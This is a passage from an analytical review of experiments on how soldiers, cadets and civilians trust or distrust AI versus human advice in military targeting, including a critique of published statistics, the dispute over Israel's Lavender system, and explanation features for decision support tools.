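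After most of their first answers, the cadets received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing and training. The cadets could then keep or change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. They had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

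The cadets showed no preference for a human adviser. They changed their answers 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% of the time after advice from a human analyst, a difference well within chance. They responded more to how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing. How often the civilians changed their answers hardly varied with either the type of adviser or how well tested it was.

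The exact switching rates are uncertain. The paper's tables put them at 14% of advised rounds for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the overall rates in its text (6.5% and 11.6%), and Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The comparisons between advisers are probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

The cadets' behaviour also didn't match their stated opinions. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while more of the civilians agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points. Yet the cadets took an algorithm's advice as often as a person's.

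Cadets were also better than civilians at resisting bad advice. In easy rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, against 9.0% for civilians. Those rates include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

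Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this result but say they cannot prove it. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), overstates the evidence, because the researchers did not train anyone. They compared cadets with civilians, and the two groups also differed in nationality, in the share of men (72% of cadets, 43% of civilians) and in the year they took part. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

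### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion" in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians', and conclude that the two groups were about equally averse. They say they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are too large to include only those rounds.

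Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice. The 236 cadets should therefore have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the reported 516. The same calculation for the 702 civilians gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted the first answer about half the time, whether or not that answer was correct. Counting only the rounds with contradictory advice would have given about 262 for the cadets and 780 for the civilians.

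Most of the 229 rounds that the paper scores as rejections of correct advice must be rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed on the right answer and the cadet sensibly kept it. The AI was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258. A cadet can reject correct advice only after giving a wrong first answer, so for all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have had to be wrong in at least 89% of those rounds. Cadets who guessed would have been wrong 50% of the time, and these cadets were wrong 23% of the time.

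On this scoring, even a cadet who always followed the AI's advice would look averse. If a cadet's first answers are right 77% of the time, as in practice, and the advice is right half the time, both are right in 38.5% of rounds, and each of those rounds counts as aversion. A cadet who ignored all advice would score 50%. Cadets can therefore score only between 38.5% and 50%, while civilians, who were right just 52% of the time in practice, can score between 26% and 50%. A score of about 45% is in the middle of the cadets' range but near the top of the civilians' range.

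Removing the agreements gives a rough estimate of how often each group rejected correct advice:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Rounds with correct AI advice** | 258 | 796 |
| **First answer already right** | 199 | 414 |
| **First answer wrong** | 59 | 382 |
| **Kept the wrong answer** | 30 | 304 |
| **Rejection rate** | 51% | 80% |

The estimate assumes that first answers were as accurate in the easy rounds as in practice, and it changes a lot if they weren't. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 65% under time pressure, their rejection rate would be about 68%. If the civilians' accuracy rose to 70% with experience, their rejection rate would be about 67%. The cadets may have been much less averse than the civilians or no different, and the published rates of 44.4% and 45.1% aren't enough to tell which. Kahn and colleagues also found aversion far more common than automation bias in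 both groups, but the agreements inflate that difference too.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is better supported. Cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds of wrong advice (7.8%), while civilians made 143 in about 796 (18.0%). Both rates are close to the adjusted ones.

Even the corrected rejection rates don't establish algorithm aversion, because the advisers were right only half the time on a two-way question, which is no better than a coin toss. The participants couldn't have known this, since they received feedback only in the practice rounds, before any adviser appeared. Cadets who gave more weight to an "extensively tested" adviser were following a sensible rule, but it could not have made them more accurate in this experiment, because that adviser was right no more often than one still in testing.

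### Civilians in nine countries

The full survey by Horowitz and Kahn covered about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, so many were close to guessing. They changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice.

Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. When the adviser was still being tested, they changed their answers more often for an AI than for a human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may regard even an unfinished algorithm as better than an unready analyst.

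The gap closest to the Israeli one appeared among people with perfect practice scores. They switched about 24% of the time for a well-tested analyst and about 20% for a well-tested AI, so they discounted an algorithm slightly more than a person described the same way.

One regression in the paper seems to show the opposite, linking AI advice to 4.5 percentage points more switching, but that gap would appear even if people treated the two advisers identically. The regression covers all 90,160 rounds, including the roughly 11% in which participants received no advice and could not switch. Averaging those rounds with the human-analyst rounds would lower a switching rate of 23% to about 18.5%, a difference of 4.5 points.

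Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how familiarity with AI affects reliance on it. They combined knowledge of AI, exposure to it and experience using it into one index. The predicted rate of switching answers after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as scores increased, then fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, automation bias among people who know a little, and better-judged reliance among the well informed. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence.

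A switching rate alone can't support that interpretation, because it counts changes to right and wrong answers alike. Horowitz and Kahn have better evidence from people who scored below 60% in practice. When these people switched on an algorithm's advice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. The top of the curve is less certain because few people scored that high. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index whose highest score was 0.86.

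The survey also suggests that evidence of testing does little to persuade sceptics. People with above-average trust in AI switched substantially more often when the algorithm was well tested, but testing made less difference to people with below-average trust.

### Officers at the US war colleges

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) varied civilian deaths in a survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Neither aircraft study covered risk to civilians. He ran the survey in October 2023 and received nearly 100 usable responses, according to his essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

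Lushenko used a *conjoint experiment*, a method from market research. The researcher describes something by a list of attributes, varies them all at random and asks people to rate each version. The effect of an attribute is the average rating of versions with one value of that attribute minus the average rating of versions with another. The effects of the other attributes tend to cancel out because they vary at random. Each person sees only a few of the thousands of possible combinations, but a modest sample can show which attributes matter most.

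Each officer rated nine versions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The versions differed in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, precision and autonomy, how many civilians died and how many soldiers it saved. Officers rated their trust from 1 to 5, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1. These were some of the effects:

| Change in the description | Change in trust |
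|---|---|
| **Highest civilian deaths instead of 0–2** | −0.31 |
| **Full autonomy instead of shared human control** | −0.09 |
| **High contribution to the mission instead of medium** | +0.05 |
| **Intelligence collection instead of strikes** | +0.07 |
| **International regulation instead of none** | +0.09 |
| **Maximum precision instead of moderate** | +0.11 |

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect in the table, equal to about 1.2 points on the original five-point scale. Average trust at the highest level of deaths was 0.47, just below the neutral midpoint. One officer distrusted any system that would cause 1,000 to 2,000 civilian casualties to save at most two soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers.

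This resembles the Israeli finding but doesn't replicate it, because Lushenko had no human comparison. Officers might have rated a human-run operation just as low if it had killed as many civilians. The deaths were also a result of using the technology, not a forecast attached to a recommended strike. A system that has killed a thousand civilians may well work poorly, so it could be reasonable to trust it less.

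The autonomy result is more relevant to a decision support system (DSS), which leaves the decision to a human. Trust averaged 0.68 for technology under shared control and 0.59 for fully autonomous technology, and it fell further when the autonomous technology carried out strikes. Some of the distrust that officers express towards military AI may therefore not apply to a DSS. The scenarios describe technology used on the battlefield, although Lushenko presents the article as a study of strategic decision-making, and the officers never had to accept or reject any advice.

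In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. He reports in the Modern War Institute essay that they trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed most to the mission. This gives some reason to doubt that officers in training are well calibrated, although a trust rating does not measure whether these cadets would have followed wrong advice.

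### Australian trainees and battlefield labels

For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues measured decisions instead of ratings. In 2024, they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The trainees could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The stranger turned out to be holding either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or camera.

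Some clips had text labels like those of vision AI, software that detects and classifies objects on a screen. The labels were correct in a third of the clips and wrong in another third, and the remaining clips had none. The first 54 trainees saw clear video. The labels made no significant difference to their decisions, so the researchers darkened and blurred the video for another 27 trainees, expecting them to need more help. The labels again had no significant effect:

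| Share of decisions that were correct | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clear video** | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| **Blurred video** | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The report presents these figures as results for one of its two series of clips, but they probably cover all the clips, because they average to the overall rates for both series (77.6% and 69.4%).

The experiments had so few trainees that they could have missed a real effect. In the blurred round, 27 people made 12 decisions each, or about 108 decisions for each type of label. The margin of error for the difference between correct and wrong labels is about 12 percentage points, or more if each person's decisions tend to be alike. The data are compatible with a 9-point benefit from correct labels.

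The trainees also made many mistakes that a good label could have prevented. In one series, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. For clear video of a figure in military clothing with wrong labels, the researchers' model estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision if the figure held a rifle, but only 32% if it held the camera. By that estimate, most trainees would have shot the person with the camera. This suggests that they were ready to fire, although the researchers conclude elsewhere that they hesitated. Correct labels might have helped most in the camera clips, but the model estimates one average effect for a whole series, so it could miss a benefit confined to those clips.

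In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest reasons why the labels had so little influence. They had told the trainees beforehand that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. People may also be more comfortable relying on their own eyes. Many trainees said they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed its first mistake. Half of the labelled clips had wrong labels, so this distrust was largely deserved, and it is weak evidence of how soldiers would treat a system that is usually right.

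A smaller Belgian experiment also found little sign that AI advice changed decisions. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers play drone operators, sometimes with AI advice. Participants attacked in 96% of cases where the grounds for attacking were clear, and in 60% of those where an attack could kill enemies but also endanger civilians or infrastructure. Salatino and colleagues report no effect of AI advice on the attack rate, but the advice may still have changed individual decisions, since recommendations to attack and to hold fire could cancel each other out. Participants felt less responsible for their decisions with AI advice, averaging 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it.

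### Why the results differ

| | Participants | Task | Human adviser for comparison | Civilians at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kahn and colleagues** | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Identify aircraft | Yes | Not mentioned |
| **Horowitz and Kahn** | 9,000 civilians | Identify aircraft | Yes | Not mentioned |
| **Lushenko** | Nearly 100 officers | Rate trust in a technology | No | Varied |
| **Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues** | 81 trainee officers | Shoot or hold fire | No | The stranger, if unarmed |
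| **Salatino and colleagues** | 36 cadets and officers | Attack or hold fire | No | Varied |

Unlike the Israeli experiments, none of these studies varied both the source of the advice and the number of civilians at risk. The gap in the Israeli experiments was widest when collateral damage was high, so a small gap or none in a task that never mentions civilians is consistent with their results.

The tasks also differ in how well people can check the advice. A cadet can compare the aircraft's wings and tail with the guide, and an Australian trainee can look at what the stranger is holding. An officer who receives a building nominated as a target often can't see why it was chosen and has to rely on whoever nominated it, so the source matters more. Deciding to strike also involves a moral judgement about acceptable deaths, and people may object to software making it even if they trust the software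 to recognise an aircraft.

Participants in the aircraft studies also knew how well tested each adviser was, so they had less need to guess its quality from the label "AI" or "human analyst". The results for well-tested and untested advisers in the nine-country survey suggest that people make different assumptions about the quality of AI and human advisers.

Asking cadets for a first answer may also have hidden some distrust, because the source of the advice can't affect people who are set on their answer. Suppose 80% of cadets would never change their answer, and the other 20% would always switch when an analyst contradicted them but only three times in four when an AI did. Cadets as a whole would then switch 20% of the time when contradicted by the analyst and 15% when contradicted by the AI. Because the advice agrees with the first answer in half of all rounds, the difference across all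 rounds would be only 2.5 points, which a study the size of West Point's could easily miss.

Researchers could test the effect of stakes by telling some participants in the aircraft task that the plane might be an airliner with 200 people on board. They could then see whether a gap between the human and AI advisers appeared only in that group.

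## Why high stakes raise distrust, and what overrides it in war

*The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test outside the military. In it, 143 students in Germany imagined selling a service and chose whether an algorithm or a human expert should carry it out. They knew that the algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the expert 60%. Drawing a card determined whether the service succeeded. Students earned €4 if it did, so choosing the expert cost them 40 cents on average. Each student saw one of six services and rated how serious the situation was.

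| Service | Average seriousness (0–10) | Chose the human expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading MRI scans** | 9.42 | 46% |
| **Driving passengers** | 8.88 | 48% |
| **Assessing criminal case files** | 8.68 | 55% |
| **Choosing recipes** | 7.87 | 39% |
| **Matching people for dates** | 6.33 | 25% |
| **Forecasting the weather** | 5.52 | 24% |

In the three most serious scenarios, 49.3% of students chose the expert, compared with 29.2% in the other three. The margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 16 points. Filiz and colleagues had predicted the opposite, expecting people to think harder about serious decisions and so notice the algorithm's better odds.

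Two explanations that could account for the Israeli results don't apply here. The students could not be cautious by rejecting both options, and they didn't have to guess how accurate each one was. But nobody's scan or criminal case depended on their choice, so some may have given up 40 cents to express a view about how hospitals and courts should work. The scenarios also differ in more than seriousness, since people know that computers already forecast the weather. Earlier studies conflict. Filiz and colleagues cite one by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann in which distrust of algorithms varied with the task, and one by Renier and colleagues in which the size of the consequences made no difference.

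The experiment shows that people can turn away from an algorithm as the stakes rise, but it doesn't explain why. Researchers have proposed three main reasons: people react badly to an algorithm's mistakes, they object to machines making moral decisions, and they fear blame.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey argue in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. They ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. Participants forecast how well business students had done, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the future forecasts of a statistical model or of a human, who in most experiments was the participant.

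Human forecasts always had more error than the model's, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the airlines. Four of the experiments varied what people saw before they chose. In all four, people who had seen the model's forecasts alongside the correct answers were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had also seen a human's forecasts, most of whom had seen the model outperform the human.

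In the largest experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. People cut their estimate for the model to 15 after seeing its forecasts, and their estimate for themselves to 8 after seeing their own. Both estimates fell by about half, but confidence in the model fell from 3.75 to 3.34 on a five-point scale, while confidence in their own forecasts fell from 2.92 to 2.78, a change that could be due to chance. People noticed their own errors, but only the model's errors seem to have reduced their confidence. Participants also rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may be why they were more forgiving of human errors.

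Dietvorst and colleagues' result could help explain a gap in trust between software and analysts that grows with civilian risk, although they did not vary the stakes. If soldiers have heard about mistakes by both but hold only the software's mistakes against it, they will think it less accurate than the analysts, and that difference matters more when a strike requires greater certainty.

The closest evidence from soldiers is weak. Many of the Australian trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after the first mistake, but half the labels were wrong. The summaries of the Israeli experiments do not mention participants seeing the replica make an error.

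The same mechanism suggests that distrust could fade as soldiers use the algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to use algorithms much more willingly when they don't see the errors. An officer who approves a strike on a house may never learn whether the man inside was a combatant, and so may never see the algorithm's mistake if he wasn't.

### Objections to machines making moral decisions

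People may trust software to identify a target but not to judge whether destroying it is worth the deaths.

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, tested this with members of the public in the United States and Canada. In one experiment, a US drone over Baghdad spots a man who matches the description of a terrorist. Either a computer system or a colonel decides to fire, and the missile misses the man and kills four children. Participants rated how acceptable it was for the computer or the colonel to make that decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. The colonel averaged 2.97 and the computer 1.69.

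In a second version, some participants read that the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Ratings rose for both decision-makers, but the computer's stayed well below the human's, so a bad outcome was not the only reason for the gap. Participants saw the computer as fairly poor at thinking and almost entirely unable to feel. These perceptions statistically accounted for much of the gap, though that analysis can't establish cause. When Bigman and Gray gave a medical computer an expressive voice and described it as having emotions, people found its decisions no more acceptable.

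These computers made the decision themselves, whereas a DSS only advises. Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide on a risky operation for an injured child. Most of them, 64, chose the doctor with advice from the computer, which is the role a DSS has. Another 32 wanted the doctor to decide without the computer, and four wanted the computer to decide.

Better performance made the computer more acceptable only when people could compare it with the doctor. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But other participants, who rated just one decision-maker, were no more accepting of a computer with a 95% success rate than of one with a 75% rate. Officers reviewing a nomination usually can't compare either, since they don't see what an analyst would have concluded from the same data.

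People may also want someone who can make an exception. In a 2020 laboratory experiment, 60 students earned money in pairs, to be split by a rule that other participants had chosen. For a small fee, each student could have the rule applied automatically by a computer or by a person who was free to substitute a different rule. More students chose the person (55%) than the computer (18%), and the rest had no preference. Hidden bias in the software can't explain this, because the computer could only carry out a rule chosen by people. Further work by Dietvorst and Daniel Bartels, described by Chicago Booth, also suggests that people expect an algorithm to maximise one specific outcome, which suits route planning but seems inadequate for weighing one person's interests against another's.

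### Moral advice to cadets

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025), by Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, tested the moral objection on 62 US military cadets. The cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a talking robot as their assistant and 21 with a human. Those with the robot followed its advice as often as the others followed the human's.

The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose among five ways of dividing the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Six million people would die if all the soldiers were sacrificed to save the civilians, and four million if all the civilians were sacrificed to save the soldiers. After giving a first answer, each cadet read the assistant's recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians.

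Of the cadets with a robot assistant, 48.8% changed their answer, compared with 47.6% of those with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start.

In their written comments, the cadets voiced a distrust of machines that, as at West Point, did not show up in how often they followed the machines. One wrote that he did not trust the morals of a computer, and another called the robot useful for intelligence but not for advice. Cadets with a human assistant sometimes disagreed with him, and one called him an idiot, but none doubted that he was capable of moral reasoning.

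With so few cadets, the margin of error on the difference between robot and human is about 26 points, so a large gap could have gone undetected. The study also had no group that answered again without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice. The cadets had worked with the robot for three months, which may have reduced a distrust that would show up in a survey of people new to the system.

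### Fear of blame

An officer can believe a target nomination is correct and still reject it for fear of having to justify it later. An officer who relied on a DSS may have only an outline on a screen to point to, while an analyst can testify about why a building looked like a command post. The fear has some basis, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human.

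Blame would make the approval gap grow with the stakes even if the officer thought both sources equally accurate. Suppose the harm of a wrong strike is four times the benefit of a correct one, so that the officer should require 80% certainty. If the officer would also be personally blamed for an error that came from software, and considers that blame half as bad as the wrong strike, the total harm is six times the benefit and the required certainty rises to 86%. An inquiry is more likely after 20 civilian deaths than after one, so blame would matter most in the strikes where the Israeli experiments found the widest gap.

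But software can also shield people from blame. *Blame the Machine?*, an experiment with 288 highly educated people in Germany, started from the idea that managers might be more willing to use an algorithm to dismiss staff than to promote them, because it spares them an unpleasant decision. An officer could likewise say that the system nominated the target and policy allowed the strike. The Belgian cadets and officers felt slightly less responsible when they had AI advice, which is consistent with this.

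The experiments with soldiers have not separated fear of blame from doubts about accuracy. Researchers could separate them by telling half of the participants that a review board will question them about any wrong strike, and the other half that the commander takes full responsibility. If fear of blame drives the aversion to algorithms, the aversion should be stronger in the first group.

### Deferring to an unreliable robot

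*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest experimental evidence that people do not generally distrust AI in lethal decisions. The participants were civilians playing the operator of an armed drone. The researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

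In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire. When it introduced itself, the robot had said it could make mistakes. Its opinions were not based on the photographs, and it disagreed with the participant at random in half of the rounds.

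| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| **First answers that were correct** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Changed the identification when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| **Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed** | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| **Correct answers after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, but most gave way when it disagreed, and in the second experiment they were less accurate than chance as a result. The robot's human appearance made little difference. One version in the second experiment was a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, much as a DSS might, and people still gave way to it 65.1% of the time.

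The reversal rates include wrong first answers as well as correct ones. If first answers in the first experiment were as accurate when the robot later disagreed as they were overall, participants gave up an estimated 53% of their correct answers and about 72% of their wrong ones. The same assumption suggests that people in the second experiment gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. That contradicts what Holbrook and colleagues found, so the assumption probably fails there.

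Participants had some reason to follow the robot. When two sources disagree on a yes-or-no question, it makes sense to go with the more accurate one. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Those who switched to the robot's answer had been less confident (about 50%) than those who kept their own (about 66%). Their main mistake was believing that the robot was competent, and they received no feedback that could have corrected that belief.

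The experiment also had no human adviser, so participants might have deferred just as often to a person. It had no low-stakes version either, so it can't show whether talk of dead children made people more or less trusting. But participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which resembles the caution of soldiers in other experiments.

West Point cadets changed their answers far less often than Holbrook's participants, perhaps because the cadets could check the advice against a picture. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check it against. An officer who can't see the reasons for a nomination is closer to their position, and may distrust software in general but have no better information to use.

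Reviews of research on civilians also find that attitudes and choices can differ. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) combined 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms, and found that people may be sceptical of them but still value their performance. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another review, which separates people who judge advice as bystanders from people who must decide whether to follow it. Bigman and Gray studied bystanders, while Holbrook and colleagues studied people who had to decide. It also seems possible to reduce aversion. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to do so and found a small average effect.

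### The dispute over Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. All six had served in the war in Gaza and dealt with AI-assisted targeting. They described something close to the opposite of algorithm aversion.

According to these officers, Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were correct. Early in the war, it then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the system had chosen a person. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and handling dozens a day. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

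That check could catch only one kind of error, and a civilian man whom the software had mistaken for a fighter would always pass it. If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it.

The Israeli military rejected this account when it appeared. It said it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it had cleared for attack. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected collateral damage.

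The two accounts are partly compatible. A directive can require an independent examination, but a busy unit may only glance at the target. A twenty-second review by one person would also matter less if other staff had studied the target before or after. But the two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people as likely militants. Neither side's account included records of how long reviews took or how many nominations officers rejected.

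Later reporting supports some of the background to the officers' accounts. In December 2024, The New York Times reported in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike. The newspaper also found that the military used up much of its pre-war list of vetted targets within days and turned to AI to find new ones. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had acted lawfully. The reporting does not establish how long anyone spent on a Lavender target, and Kahn and colleagues doubt that it was only seconds.

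### How distrustful people could approve quickly

Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they could describe the same kind of people who distrusted the software in the Israeli experiments, because several features of war can lead soldiers to use a system they distrust.

The most obvious pressure that overrides distrust in war is pace. Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which ten officers working ten hours a day could finish in two days. At ten minutes each, the same officers would need two months. An army could allow longer reviews by assigning more people or accepting fewer targets, but armies buy such software to save people and time. A reviewer with 20 seconds can't investigate a doubt that would take ten minutes to check, and can only reject the target on suspicion or let it through.

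Output quotas then penalise officers for rejecting nominations. If a unit must deliver 50 targets a day and receives 60 nominations, it has to approve at least 83% of them, whatever its members think of the software. One officer who spoke to +972 described constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets. In an ordinary week, an officer might also worry most about an inquiry into a wrong strike, but after a massacre may worry more about being blamed for sparing someone who goes on to kill.

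A quota also removes the alternative that the experiments offered, which was an analyst's target. Once a unit has worked through its analysts' list, rejecting the software's nomination may leave it with no target, so even a soldier who would always choose an analyst's target over the software's may accept the software's.

Command policy can determine whether an officer approves a strike before the officer sees the screen. An order that permits up to 20 civilian deaths makes that toll officially acceptable, which removes much of the moral decision that people are reluctant to share with a machine. Similarly, if a commander announces that the system is 90% accurate, the officer has little need to judge whether it is right. An officer who accepts that figure will approve any strike that requires less than 90% certainty. The officer could therefore approve every name while disliking the software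 and reporting low trust in it on a questionnaire.

Anger may make people readier to strike, whether a person or an algorithm nominated the target, but it may also make human judgement look worse. An officer who had used Lavender told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He added that everyone there had lost people on 7 October, and that the machine's coldness had made the work easier. Bigman and Gray's participants held a computer's lack of feeling against it, but this officer saw it as a reason to rely on the machine. Aversion to algorithms depends on what people think of the human alternative, which war can change.

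Repetition makes people check less. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants imagined leaving a cat with a feeding robot while on holiday. They could phone to check on each feeding, but only by missing something more enjoyable. The researchers made the robot fail after a run of successes, to catch those who had stopped checking. A targeting officer has even less reason to keep checking if most errors never become visible. Suppose that one nomination in ten is wrong, but a quick look exposes an error in only one nomination in 100, for instance because the target turns out to be a woman. An officer who reviews 50 nominations in a day would then have a 61% chance of finding no errors. After a few such days, the officer may think 20 seconds is more than enough to review each nomination.

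This shows how distrust and quick approval could occur together, but it doesn't show that they did. Another officer in the same position might have trusted Lavender from the start, or spent far longer on each name than the officer who spoke to +972.

### Why a voluntary experiment can't settle the matter

The Israeli experiments compared software with an analyst, whereas the officers in the Lavender accounts described how they handled software when there was often no analyst's version to compare. The experiments' finding of aversion and the officers' accounts could therefore both be right.

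Someone who agrees to take part in a study can read at leisure, stop at any time and face no consequences for approving nothing. This makes it hard to predict from studies how wartime pressures would act together. Officers short of time might rely on the software because they can't check it, or they might reject whatever they don't understand. Adding up the effects found in separate studies wouldn't help much, since a quota may matter only when time is short, and anger only when policy lets officers act on it.

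Researchers could bring some of these pressures into a military exercise. They might randomly give some officers 20 seconds for each target and others ten minutes, require some to approve a minimum number, and name either an analyst or a DSS as the source. They could also plant targets they knew to be wrong and count how many the officers approved. The exercise would show whether haste and quotas shrink the approval gap, and whether they do so by leading officers to approve more good strikes or more bad ones. It could not reproduce grief, fear or months of repetition.

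Wartime logs of review times and rejections would show whether officers really approved targets in seconds, and later intelligence might reveal how many of those targets were wrong. But the logs would not show whether the same officers would have approved the same targets just as fast if an analyst had proposed them. If they would have, the cause would be the pace of the war rather than any special trust in the machine.

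## What explanation features show and how they change reliance

An officer with 20 seconds for each target can use only what designers have already put on the screen. Suppose again that a DSS has labelled a truck as a missile launcher. Designers can add five kinds of explanation feature, each to answer a different question.

| Explanation feature | What the officer might see | Question it answers |
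|---|---|---|
| **Source data** | A drone photograph and an intercepted message | What evidence is there about this truck? |
| **Confidence or past reliability** | "Launcher, 92%" or "right in 80% of similar cases" | How likely is the label to be right? |
| **Inputs that weighed most** | The truck's length and parking place, highlighted | What did the software's answer depend on? |
| **Stated reasons** | A sentence saying that the truck is as long as a launcher and close to a depot | What is the case for accepting the label? |
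| **What would have changed the answer** | "Two metres shorter, and the label would be fuel tanker" | How close was the software to a different answer? |

### How each feature works

Source data is the simplest to provide, because the interface only has to link each recommendation to the records behind it. The officer can judge that evidence but not how the software used it, and cannot see records that the software ignored or never had. For example, three incriminating records look equally convincing whether the search found only those three or also found thirty others that pointed to a farm vehicle.

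A model computes its own confidence score. Behzad and colleagues explain that a model of many decision trees can use the share of trees that voted for an answer as its score, while a neural network usually converts its final outputs into probabilities. A score of 92% for "launcher" means the truck fits what the network learned about launchers much better than what it learned about its other categories. The score does not show why the label might be wrong, and it can be high even for an object unlike anything in the training data.

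Past reliability is a record of how often the system has been right. An overall accuracy figure doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones, so Behzad and colleagues also tested showing people the system's accuracy on similar cases. They trained a second, simpler model to predict where the main model would make mistakes, used it to sort cases into groups, and showed participants the main model's accuracy within each group. This helped people judge when to follow the AI, perhaps slightly more than a confidence score did. But the second model correctly predicted whether the main model had made a mistake only 66% of the time. Training such a model also requires many past cases with known answers, which an army may not have for its strikes.

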